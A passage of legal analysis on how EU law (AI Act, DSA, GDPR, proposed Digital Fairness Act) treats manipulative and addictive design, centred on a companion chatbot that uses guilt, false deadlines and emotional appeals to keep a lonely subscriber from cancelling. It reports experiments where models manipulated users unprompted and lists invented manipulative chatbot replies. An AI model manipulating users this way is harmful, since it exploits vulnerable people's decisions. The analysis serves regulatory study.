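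Distortion is harder to prove, but evidence that the message keeps 60 extra subscribers in every 1,000 would help. The company would reply that the woman knew the price, knew she was talking to software and could still cancel, so the message did not appreciably impair her decision. The authority could answer that the ban also covers influence that people recognise but cannot resist. It could also ask a court to judge the message from her standpoint, because the system tailored it to her.

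The case would then probably fail for lack of significant harm. A few more months of an affordable subscription is not a significant financial loss, and one message is unlikely to damage her health. The authority would do better to examine her whole relationship with the chatbot. If the chatbot had spent months discouraging her from seeing friends, and she had become seriously depressed or had spent her savings on the app, the harm could well be significant. The authority would still need to show that the system's techniques contributed to the harm and that the company could have foreseen it.

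Article 5(1)(b) does not help a lonely chatbot user, because loneliness alone is not one of the vulnerabilities it covers. It could apply if she were 14, or if the system had singled her out because she was deep in debt, but the authority would still have to prove significant harm. Article 50(1) does not help her either, since she already knows that the chatbot is an AI.

If the company did break Article 5, its size would affect the fine. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. The woman can complain to the authority, but she would have to seek compensation under other laws.

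## Manipulative design and profiling on online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans manipulative design and, unlike the AI Act, does not require significant harm. But the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The GDPR applies to almost any company that uses personal data, including one that runs a companion chatbot, but it has no rule against manipulation as such.

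### The ban in Article 25

Under Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act, a platform may not design, organise or operate its online interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67 covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect", so an authority does not have to prove intent. Article 25(3) mentions three designs on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: making some options more prominent than others, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

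Article 25 protects every user of a platform, so both consumers and small shops that sell through a marketplace can rely on it. It is much vaguer than the UCPD. It has no blacklist and does not specify whether to judge a design by its effect on an average or a vulnerable user, and there is very little case law on it.

An online platform is a service that stores what its users post and makes it available to the public, such as a social network, a marketplace or an app store. A supermarket's own website is not a platform, so a fake countdown timer there falls under the UCPD. The ban also does not cover search engines or most platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of at most €10 million. The proposed DFA would extend similar rules to all traders.

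### How much the carve-out leaves

Under Article 25(2), the ban does not apply to practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR. The DSA does not define "covered", and legal scholars disagree about what it means.

Suppose a social network hides the button for cancelling its paid plan. On a broad reading of the carve-out, the UCPD covers the hidden button because it is a commercial practice, so Article 25 does not apply even if a court finds the button fair. On a narrow reading, the UCPD covers only the practices it makes unlawful, so Article 25 could still prohibit the hidden button if a court found it fair under the UCPD.

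Oddly, the broad reading would often let businesses on a platform rely on Article 25 when consumers could not. Supporters of the narrow reading also point out that the UCPD's stated scope is "unfair" commercial practices, not all of them. But "covered" more naturally describes the scope of a law than the outcome of a case. The narrow reading would also add little in practice, because the UCPD's general clause is so wide that few manipulative designs would comply with it but breach Article 25.

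The reference to the GDPR may matter even more for AI, because nearly all personalised influence uses personal data. On the broad reading, Article 25 becomes less likely to apply as a platform tailors its manipulation more closely to one person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted in 2025 draft guidelines that some deceptive designs fall outside the GDPR and remain subject to the DSA.

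Even on the broad reading, Article 25 protects people whose decisions are neither commercial nor about their data. In October 2025, for example, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their procedures for reporting illegal content.

### Feeds and chatbot replies as part of an interface

Article 25 of the DSA covers how platforms "operate" their online interfaces, which the DSA defines as any software, including websites and apps. It could therefore apply to the recommender system that fills a feed. But the DSA defines a recommender system as something a platform uses to suggest information "in its online interface", as if the two were separate, and regulates recommender systems in other articles. On this narrower reading, Article 25 would cover an auto-play setting but not the choice of the next video, a gap that worries Leiser.

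A chatbot's replies raise a similar problem. If a subscriber can cancel only by asking the chatbot, a reply that changes the subject obstructs cancellation just as a hidden button would. A company could argue that the replies are content, like posts, and that Article 25 concerns the design around the content. That argument is weak where the chatbot handles the task itself, because the conversation then takes the place of the cancellation page.

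### Whether a chatbot is a platform at all

Most private conversations with a chatbot do not take place on an online platform, because the service does not disseminate them to the public. A companion app that lets users publish characters for others to talk to might be a platform for that part of its service. A chatbot built into a social network would have a stronger connection to a platform, because the network is already one.

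The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That category is for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people mainly use ChatGPT as a chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI would have to consider whether ordinary conversations harm users' mental health. But Article 25 would still not apply to ChatGPT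 as a search engine, even if its replies were manipulative.

The table shows how much depends on the type of service.

| DSA rule | Online platforms | Very large platforms | Very large search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative interfaces (Article 25) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertising labels and limits on profiling (Article 26) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation of how feeds work (Article 27) | Yes | Yes | No |
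| Protection of minors (Article 28) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A recommendation option without profiling (Article 38) | No | Yes | Yes |

### Rules on feeds and advertising

Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. A gambler would have to read those terms to learn that his feed favours videos like those he has watched to the end, and he would not learn from them that the system has started showing him betting clips after he loses money.

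Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. A platform can undermine that choice through design. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. The apps had been switching people back to the profiled feed, which the court regarded as a prohibited dark pattern. Meta appealed.

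Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements, say who paid for them and give the main reasons a user is seeing them. It also bans advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. A platform therefore may not use a diagnosis of depression to choose whom to show a gambling advertisement. Being short of money is not a special category, so this ban would not stop a platform from showing someone a loan advertisement three days before payday.

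Article 28 bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. It also requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. As Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on that duty recommend turning off auto-play and push notifications for minors by default. They also recommend not exposing minors to persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement, and encourage platforms to protect adults in the same way.

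### The fine on X

The European Commission issued the first fine under the DSA in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) against the social network X. The fine was €120 million, of which €45 million was for deceptive design, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for failings in X's advertising archive and in the access it gave researchers to public data.

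The design case concerned the blue tick beside some users' names. Twitter, as X was then called, had used the tick for accounts whose identity it had checked. X began selling it to anyone, while still describing those accounts as verified. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission reasoned that this deceived users because X did not meaningfully check who was behind an account. Readers could mistake an impersonator for the real person. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) notes that X had no duty to verify users but could not falsely suggest that it had.

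Legal critics object that the Commission in effect ignored the carve-out, since selling a misleading badge looks like a commercial practice. The Commission could answer that the badge mostly misled readers deciding whom to trust, and that this is not a transactional decision. But in its own guidance on the UCPD, the Commission counts even continuing to scroll as a transactional decision, which makes that answer harder to defend.

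A US congressional committee released the decision in January 2026, and the Commission published the 181-page text in May, as MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul it. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. The court may have to rule on the carve-out, but the case will not show how Article 25 applies to personalised manipulation, because everyone saw the same blue tick.

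### Addictive design as a systemic risk

The Commission's cases on addictive design rely mainly on Articles 34 and 35. Very large platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks each year, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. These articles make no exception for practices covered by consumer law, and the Commission does not have to show what decision a particular user would otherwise have made.

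The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out preliminary findings from February 2026 that criticise TikTok's infinite scroll, auto-play, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. The Commission said that the app constantly rewards users with new videos, which can put them into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said the parental controls demanded time and skill from parents.

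In July the European Commission reached a similar view of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It suggested that Meta turn off auto-play and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system less focused on engagement.

A further finding against TikTok, in November, comes closer to describing a hypernudge than any of the other cases. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user has interacted with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The videos at issue were legal and complied with TikTok's own rules. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials attributed the harm to repetition, as a user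 might see hundreds or thousands of similar videos. They want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for rather than on signals such as watch time.

In the November investigation, officials obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They told journalists that they had not needed the exact algorithm, which suggests that an authority can sometimes build a case from what a system does. TikTok also holds better evidence than any outsider could collect. According to an internal review described by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the unmodified feed changed what people watched.

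None of these findings is final. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply, and TikTok has called the February findings "categorically false". The evidence is harder for outsiders to judge because the Commission generally presumes that the information it collects is confidential, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that Meta could not have known it had to switch off infinite scroll and auto-play, because Articles 34 and 35 never mention them. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on minors. On this account, the findings are mainly the start of a negotiation, because a company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments to change its design. The X case took about 17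 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision, so a final decision on Meta might not come until 2027 or later.

This objection is stronger against the remedies than against the finding of a breach. Article 35 expressly lists changes to design and recommender systems as possible measures, and two recitals mention addictive behaviour. According to the Commission, TikTok had also identified some of the risks in its own assessments, which makes it harder to call them unforeseeable. It is much less certain that the law requires auto-play to be off by default.

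Risk assessment is also well suited to serious harms that affect only a small share of users. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU. If its feed seriously harmed one in 200, that would be 850,000 people, even though a study of the average user might find almost no effect. But risk assessment does little for an individual user, because a platform can comply with Articles 34 and 35 and still harm some of its users.

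### What data protection law adds

The GDPR applies whether or not a service is a platform. It requires every use of personal data to be lawful, fair and transparent, and to have a legal basis such as the person's consent, the performance of a contract or the company's legitimate interests. Inferences about a person are also personal data, so a company that labels a user "lonely after 11 p.m." has to justify creating and using that label.

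The EDPB interprets fairness as something close to a rule against manipulation. Under its guidelines on data protection by design, companies should not deceive people or exploit their needs or vulnerabilities. That principle could apply even where someone has consented. But the principle is broad, and authorities have more often decided cases on firmer grounds, such as the lack of a legal basis.

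The provider of a companion app needs to process a user's messages to answer them, and can usually rely on its contract with her to do so. It would be much harder to argue that the contract requires the provider to predict when she is most likely to give in to a discount. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the CJEU held that a company can rely on the contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that personalised content on a social network met that test. It also held that Meta could not rely on its legitimate interests to personalise advertising without users' consent. The app's provider would probably also need consent to make such predictions, although it might argue that keeping existing customers is a different purpose from selling advertising.

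Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. The EDPB's 2023 guidelines on deceptive design in social media describe interfaces that fail this standard by overloading people with requests, hiding privacy settings or using "emotional steering". Emotional steering uses words or images to make people feel safe, frightened or guilty so that they share more data. A chatbot that says it will feel like a stranger unless the user lets it remember everything would be a clear example. The guidelines concern choices about data, so they do not directly cover a guilt-inducing message meant only to sell a subscription.

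Special categories of data have stronger protection, and a commercial app will usually need explicit consent to use them. The CJEU interprets these categories broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy can reveal health data even when the medicine needs no prescription. A message about antidepressants would therefore count as health data, and an inference that a user is depressed probably would too. Loneliness is not an illness, so an inference that a user is lonely might not count unless the company used it to estimate the user's mental health.

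### Automated decisions under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is the rejection of a loan application without human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

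Manipulation fits this rule poorly because the user makes the final decision. A company may automatically decide to send her a message, but one message rarely affects her as much as losing a loan. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 recognise exceptions, such as when someone in financial difficulty regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, takes one out and falls further into debt. The loan advertisement before payday could therefore come under Article 22 even though the DSA's limits on advertising do not stop it.

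Article 21 is simpler to use. Anyone can object to direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. The user does not have to prove that the marketing was manipulative or that it worked, but she has to know it is happening.

### The Replika decision

The leading data protection case on a companion chatbot concerns Replika, an app made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was concerned about risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

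In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, mainly because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing personal data, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no effective way to check users' ages, although it said that minors could not use the app. The Garante found that the age checks Luka later introduced were still deficient, and it opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the chatbot. It is unclear whether Luka appealed.

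None of the three grounds required the Garante to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone. That made the case easier to prove, since an investigator can read a privacy notice and test an age check. But a company could correct all three failings without changing its chatbot's conversations much.

### What data protection law can and cannot stop

Data protection law is most useful before a company creates a manipulative message. If a company has no legal basis for inferring loneliness from private chats, an authority can order it to stop making the inference and delete the results. The authority does not have to show that the inference changed anyone's behaviour, so it avoids the problem of proof that arises under the UCPD and the AI Act. Article 82 of the GDPR also allows people to claim compensation for distress, although they must prove that they suffered damage.

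The GDPR does much less about manipulation that needs no knowledge of the individual, such as the unpersonalised replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested. An app has to process the goodbye to send such a reply, so the GDPR applies, but answering a message is an ordinary part of the service. The app would send the same reply even if it deleted every stored profile.

Profiling is harder to separate from manipulative design when a model learns from user data in training. A company could use thousands of past conversations to train a model to retain subscribers by making them feel guilty, then delete the conversations. The GDPR applied to that use of the conversations, but the finished model may send the same guilt-inducing message to a new user about whom it has no data. An authority would have to argue that the training was unlawful or unfair, long after the conversations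 had been deleted.

### The companion chatbot under both laws

The DSA offers the lonely subscriber very little protection. Her conversation with the companion chatbot is private, so the app is probably not an online platform covered by Article 25. If the chatbot were part of a social network, the network would be a platform, but it could argue that Article 25 does not apply because the UCPD already covers a message about cancelling a paid subscription. The network would have to assess whether its chatbot harms users' mental health only if it were very large.

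The GDPR gives her a stronger case. The company can store her messages so that the chatbot can continue a conversation, but it would struggle to justify using them to detect when she is lonely and offer her a discount then. If she agreed to that use because the chatbot made her feel guilty, her consent may be invalid. The false ten-minute deadline remains mainly a matter for consumer law.

The company could delete the loneliness label and send every departing subscriber the same line about missing them. That would remove most of the data protection problem, but the line might still persuade subscribers to stay. If a subscriber had told the chatbot a minute earlier that she felt lonely, it could also use that remark without any stored profile.

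Before complaining, a user can ask the company for a copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR, including what it has inferred about her. A record that she is lonely after eleven at night would support a complaint to the data protection authority. The consumer authority could also use it as evidence that the company knew when she was easiest to influence.

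## What the proposed Digital Fairness Act would change

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the UCPD but keep most of its substance. The general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the blacklist would move into the new law. A further chapter would add more specific rules for digital trade, several of which are relevant to AI-driven manipulation. The European Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal.

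### Why the directive would become a regulation

A regulation would reduce differences between countries. In its memorandum to the proposal, the European Commission also calls a regulation a "legal precondition" for central enforcement. The Commission can currently coordinate national authorities but cannot fine a trader under the UCPD.

Article 35(6) of the proposed DFA would let the Commission fine a trader up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The procedure would come from a proposed new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, which is why *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) describes the fines as part of a separate enforcement reform. If lawmakers adopted the DFA alone, enforcement would probably stay with national authorities.

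The Commission could act only against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current cooperation rules, these are practices that harm consumers, or are likely to, in at least two-thirds of the member states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the EU's population. A companion app popular across Europe could qualify, but the Italian authority would still handle an app whose users nearly all live in Italy.

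The German government argued in October that the EU should amend its existing consumer directives, and that nobody had sufficiently shown the need for a regulation, according to press reports summarised in Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). An amended directive could contain every ban in the DFA but could not give the Commission rules to enforce directly, so the dispute is partly about who should have the power to punish traders.

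According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the new digital rules automatically unfair. This could make cases much easier to prove. If a rule requires an off switch and the app has none, the authority would not also have to show that the missing switch changed anyone's decision.

### Staying on an app as a transactional decision

Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service can be a transactional decision. This would make the view in the Commission's 2021 guidance binding for chatbot conversations as well as feeds.

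The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would then be more useful as legal evidence, because staying longer would clearly count as a decision. An authority would still have to show material distortion, and a company could reply that an extra 82 seconds of chat is too little to matter. Internal data showing that the same trick adds an hour a week would be harder to dismiss.

The clarification matters most for free chatbots. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* argues that advertising gives AI companies the same incentives that degraded social media, including a reason to foster emotional dependency so that users find it harder to leave. Users of a free chatbot may never buy anything from it, but under Article 3(3) an authority could still examine how it kept them talking.

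### A new test of vulnerability

Article 5(3) of the proposal refers to disability, age, credulity or a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", whereas the UCPD refers to infirmity, age or credulity. The quoted wording comes from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices, where it is only one of several factors.

Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). Under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", she argues that money worries, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness can all change how people respond to commercial pressure.

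The new wording is broader than the directive's because it can cover a recent bereavement, which is neither an infirmity nor a form of credulity. The funeral director's widower would therefore have a good claim to protection. But a trader could cite the new requirement of gravity against the 2021 guidance, which takes a broader view of vulnerable situations. Someone who is only tired and lonely at midnight might have less protection than under the guidance, though more than under the text of the directive alone.

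Some members of the European Parliament doubt that the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers makes sense online. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the social democrat Christel Schaldemose told a committee that most people can fall for deception online and that everyone is at risk. The liberal Jeannette Baljeu expressed a similar view. If they pressed that view in negotiations, they would face the familiar question of what special protection children would still have.

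### The general ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording largely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover a supermarket's own website, a private companion app and ChatGPT's search function, which all fall outside Article 25.

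The DFA's overlap with the DSA could be clearer. Article 25 of the DSA does not apply to practices that the UCPD covers, and the Commission wants references to the UCPD in other laws to be read as references to the DFA. Since the DFA deals with manipulative interfaces much more directly than the UCPD does, the exception in Article 25 could widen. The DSA's ban would then mainly protect businesses that use platforms, and consumers making non-commercial decisions. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks for clarification, because several authorities could be responsible for the same design.

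It is unclear whether Article 10 covers the text a model writes. A company could again argue that a chatbot's replies are content and not part of the interface, although this is hard to defend where the chatbot itself handles purchases or cancellations. Even if the argument succeeded, it would help the company less than under the DSA, because the replies would still be commercial practices under the general clause. The authority would then have to prove that the company lacked professional diligence and that the replies were likely to affect consumers' decisions, instead of relying on an automatic finding of unfairness.

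### The ten blacklisted designs

The proposal would add a new part to the blacklist, naming ten designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported the same number two days before the proposal was published. The left column of the table follows Eastmoney's list from the leaked draft, so the official wording may differ slightly. The right column gives invented examples of how a chatbot might use each design.

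| Blacklisted design | A chatbot's version |
|---|---|
| Making it much harder to cancel than to sign up | Answering each request to cancel with another question |
| Hiding prices or automatic renewal | Offering a free month without mentioning that a paid plan follows |
| Falsely suggesting that the user has no choice | Telling a user that the free plan has closed when it is still open |
| Making false or unqualified claims about stock or popularity | Inventing the claim that most customers pick the dearer plan |
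| Stressing scarcity repeatedly during checkout | Mentioning in three replies running that few places remain |
| Preselecting extra items or larger quantities | Adding insurance to an order unless the customer objects |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Hoping that a user's sick father won't miss the low-salt recipes |
| Asking users repeatedly to reverse a decision | Bringing up the rejected paid plan every evening |
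| Using confusing double negatives | Asking whether a customer would rather not stay unsubscribed |
| Faking a notification that someone has contacted the user | Sending an alert about a message from a person who does not exist |

Existing law already prohibits some of these designs. For example, a false claim about stock is a misleading action if it is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. If such claims were blacklisted, authorities would no longer have to show this likely effect. Blacklisting would be a bigger change for guilt-inducing remarks and nagging, because authorities now have to rely on the general clause or the rules on aggressive practices.

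A company would probably object that the list covers designs, and that a sentence a model wrote once is not a design. That objection is fair for a single unusual reply, but much weaker if the company rewarded the model for retaining customers or if its logs contain thousands of similar replies. The authority would need those logs anyway, because even under a blacklist it must prove that the practice occurred, though not that it had an effect.

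None of the ten entries on the list seems to cover the reply that kept people longest in the experiments on companion apps, which was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to tell them. Such a hint need not contain a false statement, a claim about scarcity or a repeated request. A plea that the chatbot needs the user also seems to fall outside the list, unless an authority can treat it as presenting leaving as the wrong choice.

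Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add such tactics by delegated act, which it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the limits of this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Adding a new version of a known trick should fall within the power, but a new entry banning all emotional appeals by chatbots would look more like a political choice that Parliament and the Council ought to make.

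### Personalised advertising and "reasonable certainty"

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses special categories of data, such as health or religion. The DSA already imposes these limits on online platforms, and the proposal would extend them to other traders. For example, an online pharmacy could not use a customer's antidepressant orders to choose which advertisements to show her.

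The loan advertisement before payday would escape these limits, as it does under the DSA. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, its study of the proposal's costs and benefits, might have covered it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 contains no such ban. Ströbele Romero reports that a Commission official told journalists personalised advertising remains a lawful business model, but that does not explain why the Commission dropped a ban limited to advertising that exploits vulnerabilities.

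The general clause and the rules on aggressive practices could still apply to the loan advertisement. But the authority would have to prove its case on the facts, the burden the new chapter is supposed to reduce.

It is also unclear whether Article 12 covers a sales pitch in a chat. If a company pays for its product to appear in the conversation because of the user's profile, that looks like targeted advertising. If the assistant recommends its own provider's paid plan based on the user's last message, the provider could deny that this is targeted advertising. Articles 26 and 27 deal separately with software that shops on a consumer's behalf.

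### Personalised prices

Traders must already tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Article 13 would also prohibit a personalised price where the trader bases it on profiling in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The ban should apply equally to a price that a model proposes in conversation, because it concerns how the trader arrived at the price.

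Suppose a lender's model picks out 1,000 customers as being in serious financial trouble, and is right about 70% of them. If the lender charges all of them more, it will overcharge about

1,000 × 0.70 = 700

vulnerable people. Yet for any one customer it can say that there was a 30% chance she was not vulnerable at all. Whether 70% amounts to reasonable certainty is a question the courts would have to answer. If they set the threshold at 90%, the lender could profit from 700 vulnerable people without knowing, in the legal sense, that any of them was vulnerable.

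The authority's case is harder to prove if the model never sorts customers into categories. The model might learn, for example, that people who write short messages late at night accept higher prices. The company would have no record describing those customers as vulnerable, so the authority would have to argue that the company should have known, but Article 13 refers to what the trader knows.

Under Articles 12 and 13, traders do not have to process additional personal data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes that this makes the bans narrower than the headlines suggest. There is a decent reason for the limit, however, since a duty to identify every vulnerable customer would require the kind of profiling that worries privacy groups. EDRi objects to rules that apply only to minors partly because they lead to age checks in more places.

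### An off switch for addictive features

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the DFA and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the DFA concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among them. According to press reports on the leaked draft, the AI interactions are ones where a system simulates an interpersonal relationship to keep the user engaged.

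Adults would have the right to turn these features off. The European Commission would apply the rule to features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. A company could therefore not avoid the rule by saying that its model had learned clingy behaviour without being designed to. The Commission could also add features to the list by delegated act. For minors, the KIDS Act would require providers to avoid relationship-like behaviour "likely to create emotional dependencies", as Roeingh explains.

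This is the DFA's clearest example of a rule about what a model does during a conversation, and one of the hardest to put into practice. A simulated relationship is spread across the chatbot's name, its memory and the tone of thousands of replies, so it is harder to remove than autoplay, which a company can turn off with one line of code. The company could instruct the model to stop acting like a friend, but a model that has learned in training to retain users may not follow that instruction completely. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, the model sometimes used manipulative tactics even when nobody had instructed it to.

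People who pay for a companion app are paying for the simulated relationship. The switch would be more useful if it let them keep a friendly chatbot that remembers their day but turn off its attempts to prolong a chat. It is unclear whether Article 17 would require that distinction or allow a company to offer only a choice between a simulated friend and a plain assistant.

### Why the features stay on by default

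The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for all users. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission rejected this in its impact assessment partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave journalists the better argument that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks in exercise or language apps. She said the option to turn them off would have to be very visible.

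The default matters because many people never change their settings. If only 10 in every 100 users do, 90 will have the addictive features if these are on by default, but only 10 will if they are off, even though users have the same choice in both cases. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to have to opt in to such features. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of wider public support.

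EDRi had asked for more in its consultation submission, *A fair digital future at risk*, which argued that people should never have to opt out of exploitation and that traders should have to prove compliance once manipulation is plausible. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens in Parliament, has predicted another annoying cookie banner and warned of a historic mistake. The social democrat Katarina Barley also wants the features off by default. Virkkunen's point about streaks is reasonable for a language app, but it hardly justifies the same default for a chatbot that sends pleading messages when users say goodnight.

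Article 29 might prevent some of the problems seen with cookie banners, because it would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company that hid the setting for turning off a chatbot's affection deep in its menus would probably violate the article. A company whose chatbot used emotional appeals to stop users from turning it off might also violate it.

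Companies may also treat the switch as a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature could still be unlawful under the general clause or Article 10 when users can turn it off, and wants the text to settle this. The sensible answer is yes, because users who have not noticed a manipulation will not know to switch it off.

The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category of addictive design. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The last objection is the strongest, because judging whether someone scrolls excessively requires some idea of a normal amount. But consumer law does not require a medical diagnosis to protect people from pressure, and an optional switch lets those who enjoy a feature keep using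 it. ITIF's argument would be stronger against a ban for adults.

### Arguments about whether the law is necessary

Technology companies mostly argue that the EU already has enough law. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued this in the consultation. They are right that many of the designs on the new blacklist could already be unlawful under the UCPD.

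Domínguez de Olazábal concedes this, but replies that it has not stopped the practices from spreading, because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex assessments each time. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC supports the proposal because the DSA and the AI Act each have a limited scope and the UCPD needed reworking. It wants clear red lines for websites that exploit consumers' weaknesses. Companies can design around red lines, however, so the general clause would remain important.

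Academics and campaigners had called for similar changes before the proposal. The DSA Observatory (2026) urged the Commission to blacklist unacceptable manipulative, deceptive and addictive designs. MLex's *EU digital fairness law should tackle dark patterns, addictive design, groups say* (2026) reports a March letter in which 86 campaign groups and more than 100 academics said binding rules would also improve legal certainty. *Breaking the extractive digital business model* by Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026), with contributions from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, sets out EDRi's case for making fairness the law's core principle.

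Sibony and colleagues support much of the proposal but find its title misleading, because the law would also cover offline trade. They leave open whether it would protect consumers well from AI agents and personalised prices. This is a sensible reservation about the parts of the proposal that depend most on the information a trader's system holds.

According to the press reports, the impact assessment estimates that the rules would save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, and that the benefit would be €13.7 billion a year if lost time is also counted. Businesses would face recurring costs of €678 million a year. Over ten years, the €88.4 billion averages about €8.8 billion a year, which is more than the €7.9 billion that the Fitness Check gave as its minimum estimate of all the harm. Either that minimum was far too low or the Commission is optimistic about how well the rules would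 work. Neither the savings estimate nor the Fitness Check's estimate separates harm caused by AI from other harm.

Parliament has called for legislation of this kind since 2023, and in February 2026 the Council recognised a need to close regulatory gaps. Neither has yet adopted a position on the text. Under Article 40, the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so even a quick agreement in 2027 would leave the current law in place until 2028. Twelve months is a short time for companies that would have to redesign their interfaces.

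### The companion chatbot under the proposal

Under the Commission's proposal for the DFA, the lonely subscriber who typed that she wanted to cancel could end the contract online in a few clicks and would have a right to reach a human. If the company provided a proper termination button, she would not need to discuss cancelling with the chatbot, which might help her more than any rule about what the chatbot may say.

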